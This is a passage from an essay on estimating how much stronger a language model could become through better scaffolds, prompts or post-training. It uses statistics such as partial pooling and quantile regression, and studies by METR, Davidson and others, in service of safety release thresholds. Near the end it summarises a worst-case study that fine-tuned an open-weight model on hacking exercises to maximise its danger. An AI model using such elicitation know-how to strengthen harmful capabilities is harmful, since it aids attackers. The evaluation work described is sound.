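Academic papers add another distortion, since many of them test old models and don't report the settings. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers, selected from 112,303 candidates, that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education between 2022 and early 2026. They compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale with GPT-5 at 150. The best model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best one available when the tests took place, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between tested and available models grew by about four points a year.

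The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. Most papers omit the test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead lowered the median gap to 3.83 points. The median gap was 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index. That is probably the better figure, although authors careful enough to give a date may also tend to choose newer models.

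For estimating headroom, the unreported settings matter more than the lag, because the size of every recorded gain depends on the set-up used in the first test. Gringras and Salahshoor had the full text of about a quarter of the papers. Only 21% of those that tested models capable of extended reasoning disclosed whether it was switched on, and 5.6% of those that tested models capable of using tools disclosed whether the model had any tools. Only 36 of 3,052 papers gave every setting that applied.

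If a model was first tested without reasoning, turning reasoning on later will be recorded as a large gain. A company that already tested its own model with reasoning on shouldn't expect that gain again. The size of the effect is unclear. Gringras and Salahshoor sketch nine successive downgrades that take a score on a programming benchmark from 80.8% to 9.9%, but they estimated six of the steps, and the three they took from measurements also involve switching to an older model.

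In the audit, papers with negative conclusions used models about as close to the frontier as papers with positive ones, which gives no support to the suspicion that sceptics test weak models to get the answer they want. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so it is unknown how many conclusions would change with a better model or set-up.

Favourable benchmarks and weak baselines make past gains look larger than the company should expect. But some real gains never enter the record, because few people go back to a model once its successor is out, and criminals and intelligence agencies don't publish what they find. The net correction to published gains is probably downwards, but its size is guesswork.

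### Exchangeability

The company's eleven models, ten past and one future, are *exchangeable* if, given what the company knows beforehand, the joint probability of their gains G₁, …, G₁₁ is the same in whatever order the models are listed. If the gains were written on eleven slips of paper without the models' names, every way of matching slips to names would then be equally probable. The models needn't be identical, and their gains needn't be independent.

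Exchangeability alone is enough to make a crude forecast without fitting a curve. Barring ties, the new model's gain is equally likely to take any rank among the eleven, so the chance that it will be the largest is 1 in 11, or 9%. That is more than the 5% chance the company accepts. By this reasoning, the company would need 19 past models to use the largest past gain as a 5% limit.

The company knows that its latest model is probably the most capable and that its testers have had ten earlier models to practise on, so it can't credibly treat that model as exchangeable with the earlier ones. The standard solution is to assume only that the models are exchangeable after allowing for the differences that matter. Kahneman's team did this informally. After the expert had described the other teams, someone asked him whether the present team was any better, and he thought it was slightly below average.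 The team therefore had no reason to expect a better result than the others had achieved.

The company can do the same by comparing its model only with similar ones, or by adjusting the estimate for known differences. Differences that might matter include the type of enhancement, the kind of task and the generation of the model, though whether each one does is an empirical question. But each difference the company accounts for leaves fewer matching past cases.

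### Narrow or broad?

Flyvbjerg advises using a reference class broad enough for statistics but narrow enough that its cases are comparable. With some numbers, we can say how broad the class should be.

Suppose the company now measures gains in orders of magnitude of training compute and expects the next big improvement to be a new scaffold. It has records of three past scaffolds, whose gains averaged 1.7 orders of magnitude (50 times). The average for all types of enhancement is 1.2 (16 times). Individual gains within a type have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the true averages of the types have a standard deviation of 0.3.

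The average of the three scaffolds has a standard error of 0.4/√3, or about 0.23. The overall average is much less noisy, but it comes mostly from other types, and a type's true average typically differs from it by about 0.3. The narrow class is therefore slightly more accurate here. With only one scaffold on record, the standard error would be 0.4, and the broad class would be more accurate. The two classes are equally accurate at 0.4²/0.3², or about 1.8 cases.

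### Partial pooling

The company doesn't actually have to choose. *Partial pooling* mixes the two averages, giving the narrow class more weight the more cases it has:

estimate = w × (group average) + (1 − w) × (overall average), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n).

Here n is the number of cases in the group, σ is the spread within groups and τ is the spread between them. For the scaffolds, w = 0.09/(0.09 + 0.16/3), or about 0.63. The estimate is 0.63 × 1.7 + 0.37 × 1.2, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 33). Its typical error is 0.18, smaller than the error from using either class alone. With only one scaffold on record, w would be 0.36, and with twelve it would be 0.87.

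The method also changes the upper end of the forecast, which is what a safety buffer depends on. Assuming bell curves in orders of magnitude, and treating the overall average and both spreads as known:

| Past cases used | Central estimate | Gain that one new scaffold in twenty would exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Three scaffolds only | 50 times | 290 times |
| All enhancements | 16 times | 105 times |
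| Partial pooling | 33 times | 170 times |

Partial pooling reduces the reference class problem but doesn't remove it, because the company still has to choose the groups. A scaffold for hacking could be grouped with other scaffolds or with other enhancements for hacking, which is the same problem as Alfred's. A larger statistical model can include both groupings, but it then has to estimate more spreads from the same few cases.

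The method also treats the types of enhancement as exchangeable. If the company had good reason in advance to expect more from scaffolds than from the other types, it would be wrong to pull the scaffold average down towards the rest. Pooling also can't correct selection bias in the record, because if the gains in every group are inflated, any mixture of them will be too.

τ is the least certain number in the calculation. Suppose the company estimated its τ of 0.3 from the averages of five types of enhancement. Even if it knew each average exactly, a 95% confidence interval for τ would run from about 0.18 to 0.86. The pooled estimate for a new scaffold would be about 25 times at the low end of that interval and about 46 times at the high end.

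## Grouping by type of enhancement

The company in the example expected its next big improvement to be a new scaffold, so it looked at the gains from past scaffolds. The argument for this is that each kind of enhancement works through its own mechanism. A calculator removes only arithmetic mistakes, so its gain depends on how much arithmetic the tasks contain. Writing ten answers and submitting the best one works only if at least one of the ten is right. If a model solves a task a third of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one right answer is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or 98%, but for a task the model never solves, it is zero. A scaffold that stores notes helps with long tasks, where a bare model loses track of what it has done. If the mechanism determines the gain, a new scaffold should add about as much as earlier scaffolds did, regardless of the gains from better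 prompts.

In partial-pooling notation, the argument predicts that τ, the spread between type averages, is large compared with σ, the spread within a type. The company's example used invented values of 0.3 and 0.4 orders of magnitude. Real values are hard to find, and the best available record gives the prediction little support.

### The 2023 survey

That record comes from Davidson and colleagues, who sorted the enhancements of their day into five types:

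- tools, such as a web browser or a calculator that the model learns to use
- prompting, such as showing the model a few solved examples
- scaffolding, such as a program that lets copies of a model hand each other sub-tasks
- choosing among solutions, such as submitting the most common of fifty answers
- data, meaning more or better material for fine-tuning

They aimed for a representative set of enhancements and took one paper for each. Most of their figures for compute-equivalent gain (CEG) are lower bounds, taken from cases where a small enhanced model beat a larger unenhanced one. Where the smaller model fell just short, they used the ratio of the two models' training compute as a rough estimate. If several pairs qualified on the same benchmark, they kept the highest figure unless they had a specific reason to reject it. This is sensible for lower bounds, because the highest valid bound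 is the most informative, but it also favours pairs in which the larger model happened to do badly.

| Type | CEG | Fine-tuning cost (share of original training compute) | Running cost (multiple of the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | over 13 to over 43 | 0.01% to 3.3% | 1 to 1.1 |
| Prompting | over 9 to over 26 | none | 5 to 50 |
| Scaffolding | over 10 (one scaffold) | none | 80 to 100 |
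| Choosing among solutions | 6 to over 26 | 0.001% to 0.45% | 1 to 200 |
| Data | 5 to over 3,900 | 0.04% to 10% | 1 |

The figure of 3,900 is for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. It is based on how often people preferred the model's answers, which is what the training optimised. On three other language benchmarks the CEG was over 130, and on many more there was no gain.

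Only one scaffold in the survey, LATS, has a CEG, because bare models can't attempt most of the tasks that scaffolds are built for, such as playing Minecraft or running chemical experiments. LATS searches through a tree of possible actions. With it, GPT-3.5 beat a plainly prompted GPT-4 on the programming benchmark HumanEval. OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of either model, so the CEG of 10 depends on outside guesses. Davidson and colleagues also calculated a gain of about 400 for LATS over a simpler scaffold on a question-answering benchmark, but they had only two data points and left the figure out of their summary, on which the table is based.

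These figures include only compute. Training the verifier that checks every step of a solution took about 0.001% of the original training compute, but people first had to label 800,000 steps, which would take over 1,100 hours at five seconds a label.

### Do the gains cluster?

The survey's summary gives a CEG for thirteen single enhancements. For two of them, InstructGPT and a cleaned set of scientific papers, it gives separate figures for different groups of tests. Using the lower figure for both, the geometric mean gain is 22 times for tools, 15 for prompting, 10 for the one scaffold, 11 for choosing among solutions and 19 for data. These averages are close together, but the gains from individual data enhancements range from 5 to 130 times.

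Type of enhancement accounts for 12% of the variance in the logarithms of the thirteen gains. Randomly assigning the same gains to five groups of the same sizes would account for 33% on average. Using the higher figures raises the share for type to 29%, which is still no better than chance.

The best estimate of τ from these numbers is therefore zero. With τ at zero, partial pooling puts no weight on the scaffold average, so the company's estimate is the average of all types, about 16 times. But τ is uncertain with only thirteen numbers. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from zero to about 0.35, so the 0.3 in the company's example is still possible.

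Whether the survey gave a point estimate or a lower bound predicts each number better than the type of enhancement does. The four point estimates range from 5 to 10, and the nine lower bounds from 9 to 130. This distinction accounts for 41% of the variance. The lower bounds are probably higher because each requires a small enhanced model to beat a much larger one, which happens only when the gain is large or the larger model underperforms. The types could still differ, but we can't tell from these numbers.

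CEG varies more within a single technique than between the averages of the types. Toolformer, a small model that learned to use five tools, had a CEG above 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions but no significant gain in translation, although one of its tools was a translator. A mechanism that retrieves similar text from a database had a CEG of 43 on one set of text and almost no effect on two others. For step-by-step prompting, Davidson and colleagues' first estimate was more than 9, and their second, on seven sets of questions, was 1.2 to 2. These estimates differ by a factor of at least 4.5, whereas the highest and lowest type averages differ by a factor of 2.2.

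An enhancement's type is a better guide to its cost and who can use it than to the size of the gain. Prompts and scaffolds need no training, so anyone with ordinary access to a model can try them. Fine-tuning requires either the weights or a developer who offers it as a service. A company that sells access to its model without fine-tuning can therefore leave data enhancements, which depend on fine-tuning, out of its reference class, as long as nobody steals the weights. For this reason, the type of every past gain is worth recording even if the sizes of the gains don't cluster by type.

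### METR's experiment with GPT-4

The survey compares enhancements tested on different models and benchmarks. In its 2024 study of GPT-4, METR avoided this by applying successive improvements to one base model and measuring them on the same tasks.

The 195 tasks came from twelve families. Some involved programming and computer systems, such as cloning a simple web game. There were also two easy hacking exercises and one machine-learning experiment. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the total weight. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its scaffolds. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, by which point success rates had levelled off.

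METR first changed the model and kept the same scaffold, a simple loop in which the model could run commands and see the results. Performance rose from 5% (plus or minus 2 points) for the base model, which METR gave an example of how an agent behaves, to 30% (plus or minus 6) for OpenAI's June 2023 version. That improvement was comparable to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both used METR's best scaffold.

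METR then held the model fixed and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's own format for calling tools, and added a browser, a file editor, image input and tools for structured reasoning. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and carried out the one rated highest by a *reward model*, another copy of GPT-4 fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions. Together, these changes produced the statistically insignificant rise to 38%, plus or minus 6.

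In logits, OpenAI's gain is ln(30/70) − ln(5/95), or about 2.1, and METR's is ln(38/62) − ln(30/70), or about 0.36. OpenAI's gain is about three times METR's in percentage points, but nearly six times in logits. If the error bars are independent, the margins of error are roughly 0.5 logits for OpenAI's gain and 0.4 for METR's. METR's true gain could therefore have been zero, or as much as 0.75 logits, which would have taken GPT-4 from 30% to 48%.

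Whether the company can release its model depends on which of these two precedents it uses. A gain of 0.36 logits would raise the model's score from 33% to 41%, while a gain of 2.1 logits would raise it to 80%, far above the limit of 60%. If the company tested its finished product, the score already includes the gain from its own post-training, and METR's is the relevant precedent. If it tested an unfinished version early in development, it should expect a gain closer to OpenAI's.

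The experiment is weaker evidence about types of enhancement in general. METR chose tasks partly for being neither too easy nor too hard for agents like these, which may have exaggerated the size of both steps. METR also had access only to OpenAI's limited fine-tuning service and left many obvious techniques untried, which may have understated its own step. That step combined tools, prompts, a scaffold and a way of choosing among actions, so their separate contributions are unknown.

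METR also tried two popular scaffolds written by others, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting. Both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. A record of how scaffolds change performance should therefore include some cases where performance fell.

### Two findings about scaffolds

Scaffolds have since become far more elaborate, and two analyses from 2026 reached what look like opposite conclusions about how much they matter.

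In February 2026, METR tested whether its general-purpose scaffolds were holding models back. It compared the 50% time horizons that models reached with those scaffolds and with Claude Code and Codex, the programming products that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct, and GPT-5 with Triframe, in which copies of the model suggest and rate several possible actions before every step.

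METR used the bootstrap to test whether the differences were real, repeatedly resampling its data at random and recalculating the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if anything the specialised product was worse. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR worried that Claude Code had run out of tokens, but quadrupling its budget to 32 million barely changed the result. Earlier, less formal tests with other models had also found no major improvement.

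In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. This leaderboard runs models on benchmarks in areas such as programming, web browsing and science, typically with both a general scaffold and one designed for the benchmark. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper to achieve. They estimate that progress in AI takes roughly two years to cut prices that much.

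They also predicted each score, in logits, from the benchmark and the price of the run, which together explained 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model did.

A scaffold's effect also depended on the model and the benchmark. On a scientific programming benchmark, the specialised scaffold made every model cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant, switching scaffolds helped some models and harmed others, and any two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping the same order after the switch.

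### Baseline, tasks and measure

Both findings can be true, because they answer different questions.

The studies used different baselines. METR had been using and improving its own scaffolds for years. Its preliminary measurements also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe and that GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so Claude Code and Codex each had to beat the better of two defaults. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's general scaffold requires the model to write Python code for every action, even a web search. Gundlach and colleagues warn that their results are entirely relative to this baseline, and that many scaffolds would look far better against one without tools. A competent simple loop may achieve most of the available gain, leaving little for an elaborate product to add.

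The tasks differ too. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work as it goes, whereas METR's tasks involve no human. In many of METR's runs, GPT-5 in Codex finished by offering further help, even though there was no user. Many of the scaffolds on the leaderboard were written for the benchmark they were tested on, which gave them an advantage that might not carry over to other work.

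The biggest difference is in what was measured. METR measured how long a task its agents could complete with generous budgets, while the factor of 100 is a reduction in cost at equal accuracy. A scaffold could cut costs a hundredfold without solving any additional tasks, and the saving would not show up in METR's measurement. For headroom, the saving matters if the actor is short of money, such as a small gang, but much less if the actor is a government.

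Adjusting for the price of a run also affects the comparison between scaffolds and models. Better models usually cost more, so the adjustment removes part of the difference between them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's results task by task without adjusting for price. Across all nine benchmarks, it found it about equally probable that models or scaffolds varied more, but it found an 84% probability that scaffolds varied more than models in which tasks they solved. A new scaffold can therefore solve different tasks without raising the score, which matters to a hacker who can try several scaffolds on one target.

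On other leaderboards, models account for much more of the variation than scaffolds do. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) separated the two effects on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. Among the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped properly, models accounted for 81% of the variance in ability and scaffolds for 14%. The scaffold share was 38% in the full data, but that estimate is less reliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared with only one scaffold, which made the two effects hard to separate. The 81% and 14% are also imprecise, but on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has tasks in a computer terminal and much more overlap, the scaffold share was only 8%.

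A share of variance is a poor measure of headroom, however, because it depends on which models are in the sample. SWE-bench Verified has runs from 2023 to 2026, and models improved so much over those years that any other source of variation looks small. The company wants to know how much one fixed model could improve. Bulut's estimates imply that changing the scaffold moves a model's ability by a standard deviation of about 0.6 logits on Terminal-Bench and 1.1 on SWE-bench, counting both the scaffold's general quality and its fit with the model, though some of this is noise between runs. If a model solves a task a third of the time with an average scaffold, a scaffold one standard deviation better would raise its chances to about 47% on Terminal-Bench or 60% on SWE-bench, which can be enough to cross a danger threshold even when scaffolds account for a small share of the variance.

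Direct comparisons of scaffolds also show large differences. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined models submitted to SWE-bench Verified with at least two scaffolds and found a median gap of 15.6 points between a model's best and worst scaffold. Repeated submissions with the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points, so chance and small revisions don't account for the whole gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with nine scaffolds, ranged from 34% to 63%, although Anthropic upgraded that model without changing its name, which may explain part of the range. On the same benchmark, Epoch AI found differences of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

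These are gaps between the best and worst scaffolds, so an evaluator who starts with a good one has less to gain. If the company tested its model with a well-made loop on tasks like METR's, a new scaffold will probably add little. If it used the first scaffold that ran, a gain of 15 points would not be surprising. Both cases would appear in a record under the same type.

### Overlapping types and missing ones

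The main objection to this grouping is that many enhancements fit more than one type. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their categories often overlap, since scaffolds commonly generate several candidate solutions and choose among them. METR's reward model could go under scaffolding, data or choosing among solutions. Analysts also draw the boundaries in different places. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold setting on a customer-service benchmark moved GPT-4o's success rate by up to 27 points, though on only fifteen tasks. One of the scaffold options adds solved examples to the prompt, which Davidson and colleagues would call prompting.

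Separating the types is difficult even in an experiment designed to do so. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested three scaffolds on five models and had planned to give every scaffold the same tools. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points and GPT-5.5's by only 6. But the simplest scaffold kept its original web browser, while the other two used a search tool and a text editor, so some of the 28 points may be due to the tools. The 28-point figure also leaves out runs that a software fault spoiled. Counting those as failures reduces it to 14.

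Some gains fit none of the five types. Epoch AI mentions that the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on the same customer-service benchmark between its own programming interface and the standard one. The difference involved no new technique, but an evaluator who used the standard interface would have underestimated the model by more than most enhancements add.

Techniques also move from one type to another. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers first worked on prompts, then on the information supplied to the model, then on the scaffold, and now increasingly train planning, tool use and error checking into the model itself. A scaffold that made an old model plan its work might have produced a large gain, but a new model may already plan without help. The same scaffold would then add little, and the old gain would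 be a misleading precedent even though it came from the same type of enhancement.

The most serious omission from the 2023 list is reinforcement learning that trains a model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released its first model of this kind, o1, less than a year after the survey. The list covered parts of the idea, counting step-by-step prompting as prompting and InstructGPT's reinforcement learning as data. But a forecaster who estimated each listed type separately and added up the results would have left out the most important enhancement of the following year.

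One remedy is to treat an unknown type of enhancement as another draw from the same population. Its spread is then √(τ² + σ²), which with the company's invented figures is √(0.09 + 0.16), or 0.5 orders of magnitude. This gives the same upper limit of about 105 times that the company got by pooling all enhancements. Epoch AI's estimate of roughly 10 times for early reasoning models is well within that limit and slightly below the average. The broad class would have given a reasonable forecast of the size of that gain, though not of its date. A forecast built only from the five listed types would have left that gain out.

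## Grouping by task domain

The type of enhancement was a poor predictor of how much it improved performance. The company could instead group past cases by what the tasks require, since models may have more unelicited capability on some kinds of tasks than on others.

The theory predicts little headroom for stored knowledge, more for long reasoning, and the most for taking actions when the model has not yet been trained to do so. If a model never learned the boiling point of an obscure solvent, no instruction will elicit it, though a search tool could find it. A model may have learned every rule of a twenty-step puzzle and still make a mistake partway through, so practice at long reasoning could help a great deal. A model asked to book a train ticket on a website may fail only because it writes its commands in the wrong format, which a little fine-tuning would fix.

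*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) probably takes this theory too far in concluding that post-training cannot elicit a capability that pre-training never supplied. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples was enough to produce strong reasoning, which the paper takes as a sign that the ability was already in the base model. However, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes conditions in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine its skills in new ways, not just amplify existing ones. Stored knowledge is also hard to treat as a single category. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models able to recall facts still struggled to compare or classify them unless they first wrote them down. For example, a model might know two people's birthdays but be unable to say who is older until it writes out both dates.

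### One technique, very different gains

Minerva shows how much the gain from a single technique can vary. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, made it by training Google's PaLM further on technical text. Ordinary text cleaning often strips out the symbols that give a formula its meaning, and they kept them. Davidson and colleagues estimated its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) by fitting a straight line to the scores of plain PaLM models:

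| Benchmark | CEG of fine-tuning | CEG when the model also submits the most common of many answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses (university science) | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science and mathematics) | 5 | 12 |

The largest figures deserve little trust. The biggest PaLM model used only about 67 times as much training compute as the smallest, so a figure of 1,700 relies on extrapolating well beyond the data. A flat baseline may also have inflated that figure. Eli and Joel single out Minerva's result on MATH as unrepresentative of its gains elsewhere.

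InstructGPT's CEG was more than 3,900 for following instructions, but the model showed no gain on many other language tests. The 3,900 figure has a similar weakness. Davidson and colleagues got it by multiplying two results, and nobody compared two models that far apart. Training on human demonstrations helped more than making the model 30 times larger, and reinforcement learning then helped more than making it 130 times larger. Both results were based on a score that the training had optimised.

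Direct comparisons between models show some of the spread in Minerva's CEG without a fitted line. On MATH and OCWCourses, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, so the CEG was more than 67. On GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva fell just short of the same PaLM, so the CEG was less than 9. The CEG from the same fine-tuning was therefore at least seven times as large on the first pair of benchmarks as on the second.

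But MATH and GSM8K are both mathematics, so a company that grouped its past cases by subject would put the largest and smallest gains in the table into one class. Sorting by difficulty doesn't solve this, because harder problems don't always gain more. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied an AI agent that post-trains other models. Giving the agent more tokens raised scores on GSM8K by about one point per 3.7 million tokens. On AIME 2025, a much harder competition, about 14 million extra tokens yielded one more solved problem, which could have been luck. The agent had used the extra tokens to refine its initial strategy, whereas Minerva had received a large supply of new material.

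### The same models on seven benchmarks

A fairer comparison holds the models fixed. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, wanted to know whether AI agents could do post-training, and their baselines happen to be a good before-and-after record. They took four small open-weight models and compared each base model, prompted with a few solved examples, with the version that its developer had post-trained. These are the averages, with the gains also converted to logits:

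| Benchmark | Base (%) | Post-trained (%) | Gain (points) | Gain (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.7 | 85.0 | 83 | 5.8 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 7.2 | 70.2 | 63 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 45.0 | 87.0 | 42 | 2.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 5.1 | 29.2 | 24 | 2.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 31.5 | 71.5 | 40 | 1.7 |
| HealthBench, easy questions (medical advice) | 19.1 | 43.3 | 24 | 1.2 |
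| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22.6 | 36.2 | 14 | 0.7 |

The order roughly matches the theory, with action tasks at the top and knowledge tasks at the bottom. The logits are rough for writing and medical advice, where another model graded the answers. Even the small gain on GPQA is partly due to answer format, since the base models scored below the 25% that guessing would give on its multiple-choice questions.

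The gain in function calling also took little compute. Claude Opus 4.6, working as an agent with ten hours on a single chip, raised the average score on that benchmark to about 76%. On the other six benchmarks, its training never beat a few solved examples in the prompt by more than three points. An attacker with a small budget could therefore have reached most of the headroom on one benchmark and almost none of it on the rest.

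Suppose the company has tested only a base model, which scored 33% on its hacking tasks. If hacking gains as much from post-training as programming did here, the finished model will score 73%, over the limit of 60%. If hacking gains only as much as GPQA did, the model will score 49%.

Individual models differ widely from these averages. *AutoTrainess* (2026) lists the four models separately, though its base scores were measured without solved examples. On AIME 2025, post-training added 10 points to Gemma 4B and 50 to Qwen3-4B, a model of about the same size. So even a company that knew the exact domain would have a wide range of possible gains to consider.

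### Capability boundaries

The largest study of differences between domains is *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026). They collected scores for about 5,000 post-trained models, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and tested another 2,400 themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they asked how high a score people could reach by post-training a base model trained with a given amount of compute. They call this a *capability boundary*.

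Zhang and colleagues estimated the boundary at each level of compute as the 98th percentile, the score that only one model in fifty exceeds. They chose this over the best score because the best of 500 attempts will usually beat the best of 50, even if nobody has learned anything new, and a single outlier can set the record. For example, one version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on the hardest MATH problems, while the next best version of the same base model scored 8%.

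Ordinary curve fitting goes through the middle of the data. To get a high percentile, they used *quantile regression*, which penalises errors unequally. Let y be a model's score, z the base-10 logarithm of its base model's training compute, and q(z) the height of the curve. With r = y − q(z) and τ = 0.98, the penalty, known as the *pinball loss*, is

ρ(r) = max(τr, (τ − 1)r).

A model 10 points above the curve adds 9.8 to the total, and a model 10 points below adds only 0.2. Raising the curve slightly saves 0.98 per point for every model above it and costs 0.02 per point for every model below it. These balance when there are 49 models below for each one above, so the total penalty is smallest when one model in fifty lies above the curve. (In practice they rounded off the corner at r = 0 to make the fitting easier.)

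The curve itself is S-shaped:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz)).

Here y₀ is the floor, L is the height of the rise, *a* sets where the rise happens, and β sets how steep it is. The fit constrains β to be at least zero, so the boundary can never fall as compute increases. At 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about three times GPT-3's training compute, the boundary was 83% for following instructions (IFEval), 54% for the hardest MATH problems and 42% for GPQA.

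A boundary gives a direct estimate of headroom. If a model with that much training compute scores 40% on the hardest MATH problems, current post-training could add about 14 points, judging by other models' results. Zhang and colleagues compared base models with the boundary and found a large gap on instruction following and MATH, and a much smaller one on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. That fits the theory. But the gap was also small on BBH and MuSR, which largely test reasoning, so "reasoning" is evidently too coarse a label, as "mathematics" was.

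They then tested whether the boundaries hold over time. They divided the leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each of the first three, and checked how many models from the next period exceeded it. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Later models kept exceeding the curve on MATH and, to a lesser extent, on instruction following.

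An error of two percentage points is large here. The curve was supposed to leave 2% of models above it, so the actual share could be 4%, double the intended risk. The check also counts the models above the boundary but doesn't measure how far above it they are. A flat line that ignored compute missed by an average of 3.6 points across the six benchmarks, against 2.2 for the S-shaped curve, so much of the stability comes from ceilings that were not moving much.

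### New versions of old models

A rising boundary doesn't necessarily mean that old models have headroom. In a second analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated the attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters at the start and end of their data. It rose from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of the rise comes from new base models, which unelicited capability excludes by definition, so the MATH figures don't imply that the early models could have reached 94% without retraining.

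The later data help separate the two. The 2,400 additional models date from April 2024 to March 2026. Zhang and colleagues sorted those released after the leaderboard closed into new versions of base models already on it and models from new families. The old boundaries still capped the best scores on almost every task. The exception was MATH, where several models, apparently from the new families, scored well above the old curve. This advance was also concentrated among models with a lot of training compute, and smaller models showed little sign of general improvement.

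New versions of old models are the right precedent for a company forecasting the headroom of a released model, and they suggest modest gains once many people have already worked on a model. The mathematics boundary is a poor precedent if it rose mostly because of new model families.

Two limitations weaken this evidence. People lose interest in old base models, so a lack of progress may partly reflect a lack of effort. The scores also all come from one standard testing procedure, which leaves out any gains from a tailored scaffold or a much larger token budget. Following one base model through time would be a more direct test, and the leaderboard has 633 versions of Llama 3 8B spread over the four periods, which should be enough.

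### Borrowing from a harmless domain

There are few public records like these for dangerous capabilities. Developers seldom publish how much better a model became at hacking or at planning a biological attack, and few outsiders could safely find out. A forecaster can leave those domains out or use a record from a harmless domain that seems to need the same skills, such as programming as a substitute for hacking, or science questions as a substitute for biology.

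The case for borrowing is good for hacking. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) notes that models that code well may also be able to automate cybersecurity tasks. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has suggested that hacking skill may be emerging as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Zhang and colleagues also found that three underlying factors explained about 95% of the variation in scores across their six benchmarks, and that only one clearly rose with training compute. If one general ability drives most progress, results on harmless tests should be a good guide to results on dangerous ones.

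However, that argument is about scores, and the forecast is about how much better elicitation would raise them. Models that are good at MATH tend to be good at MMLU-Pro too, yet post-training raises scores far more on one than on the other. Similarly, a programming benchmark could rank models perfectly by hacking skill and still be a bad guide to how much better elicitation would improve their hacking.

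It is harder to find a proxy for biology than for cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites evidence that success at cyberattacks rises steadily with general capability, but describes the help that models give with biological weapons as ambiguous, uneven and different at each stage. It found that models already help a great deal with information, but that their help with carrying out the whole process remains low and uncertain. A knowledge test is therefore a reasonable proxy for help with information but a poor one for help with the whole process. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and concluded that general benchmarks alone can't predict a model's effect on each. In the chemical domain, the model it tested didn't improve scientific accuracy, but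 the model's effect on practical planning came close to the level of concern.

There is also reason to think that an estimate borrowed from harmless tasks is too low for harmful ones. Developers have spent years and a great deal of money making models better at programming and mathematics. They haven't done the same for attacks, and some deliberately try to limit that ability. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says its developers excluded malware source code and collections of exploits from the training data. Recent gains in programming therefore show what is left after the easy improvements have been made, while the easy improvements in hacking may still be available.

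One reply is that hacking consists mostly of things developers have already worked on, such as using a terminal, reading code and recovering from mistakes. OpenAI tested something close to this before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing and fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They trained it on 264 hacking exercises. Its score on professional-level exercises rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and it solved none of the simulated network break-ins without hints. Three other methods added no more than four points each. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches, problems that have little to do with security.

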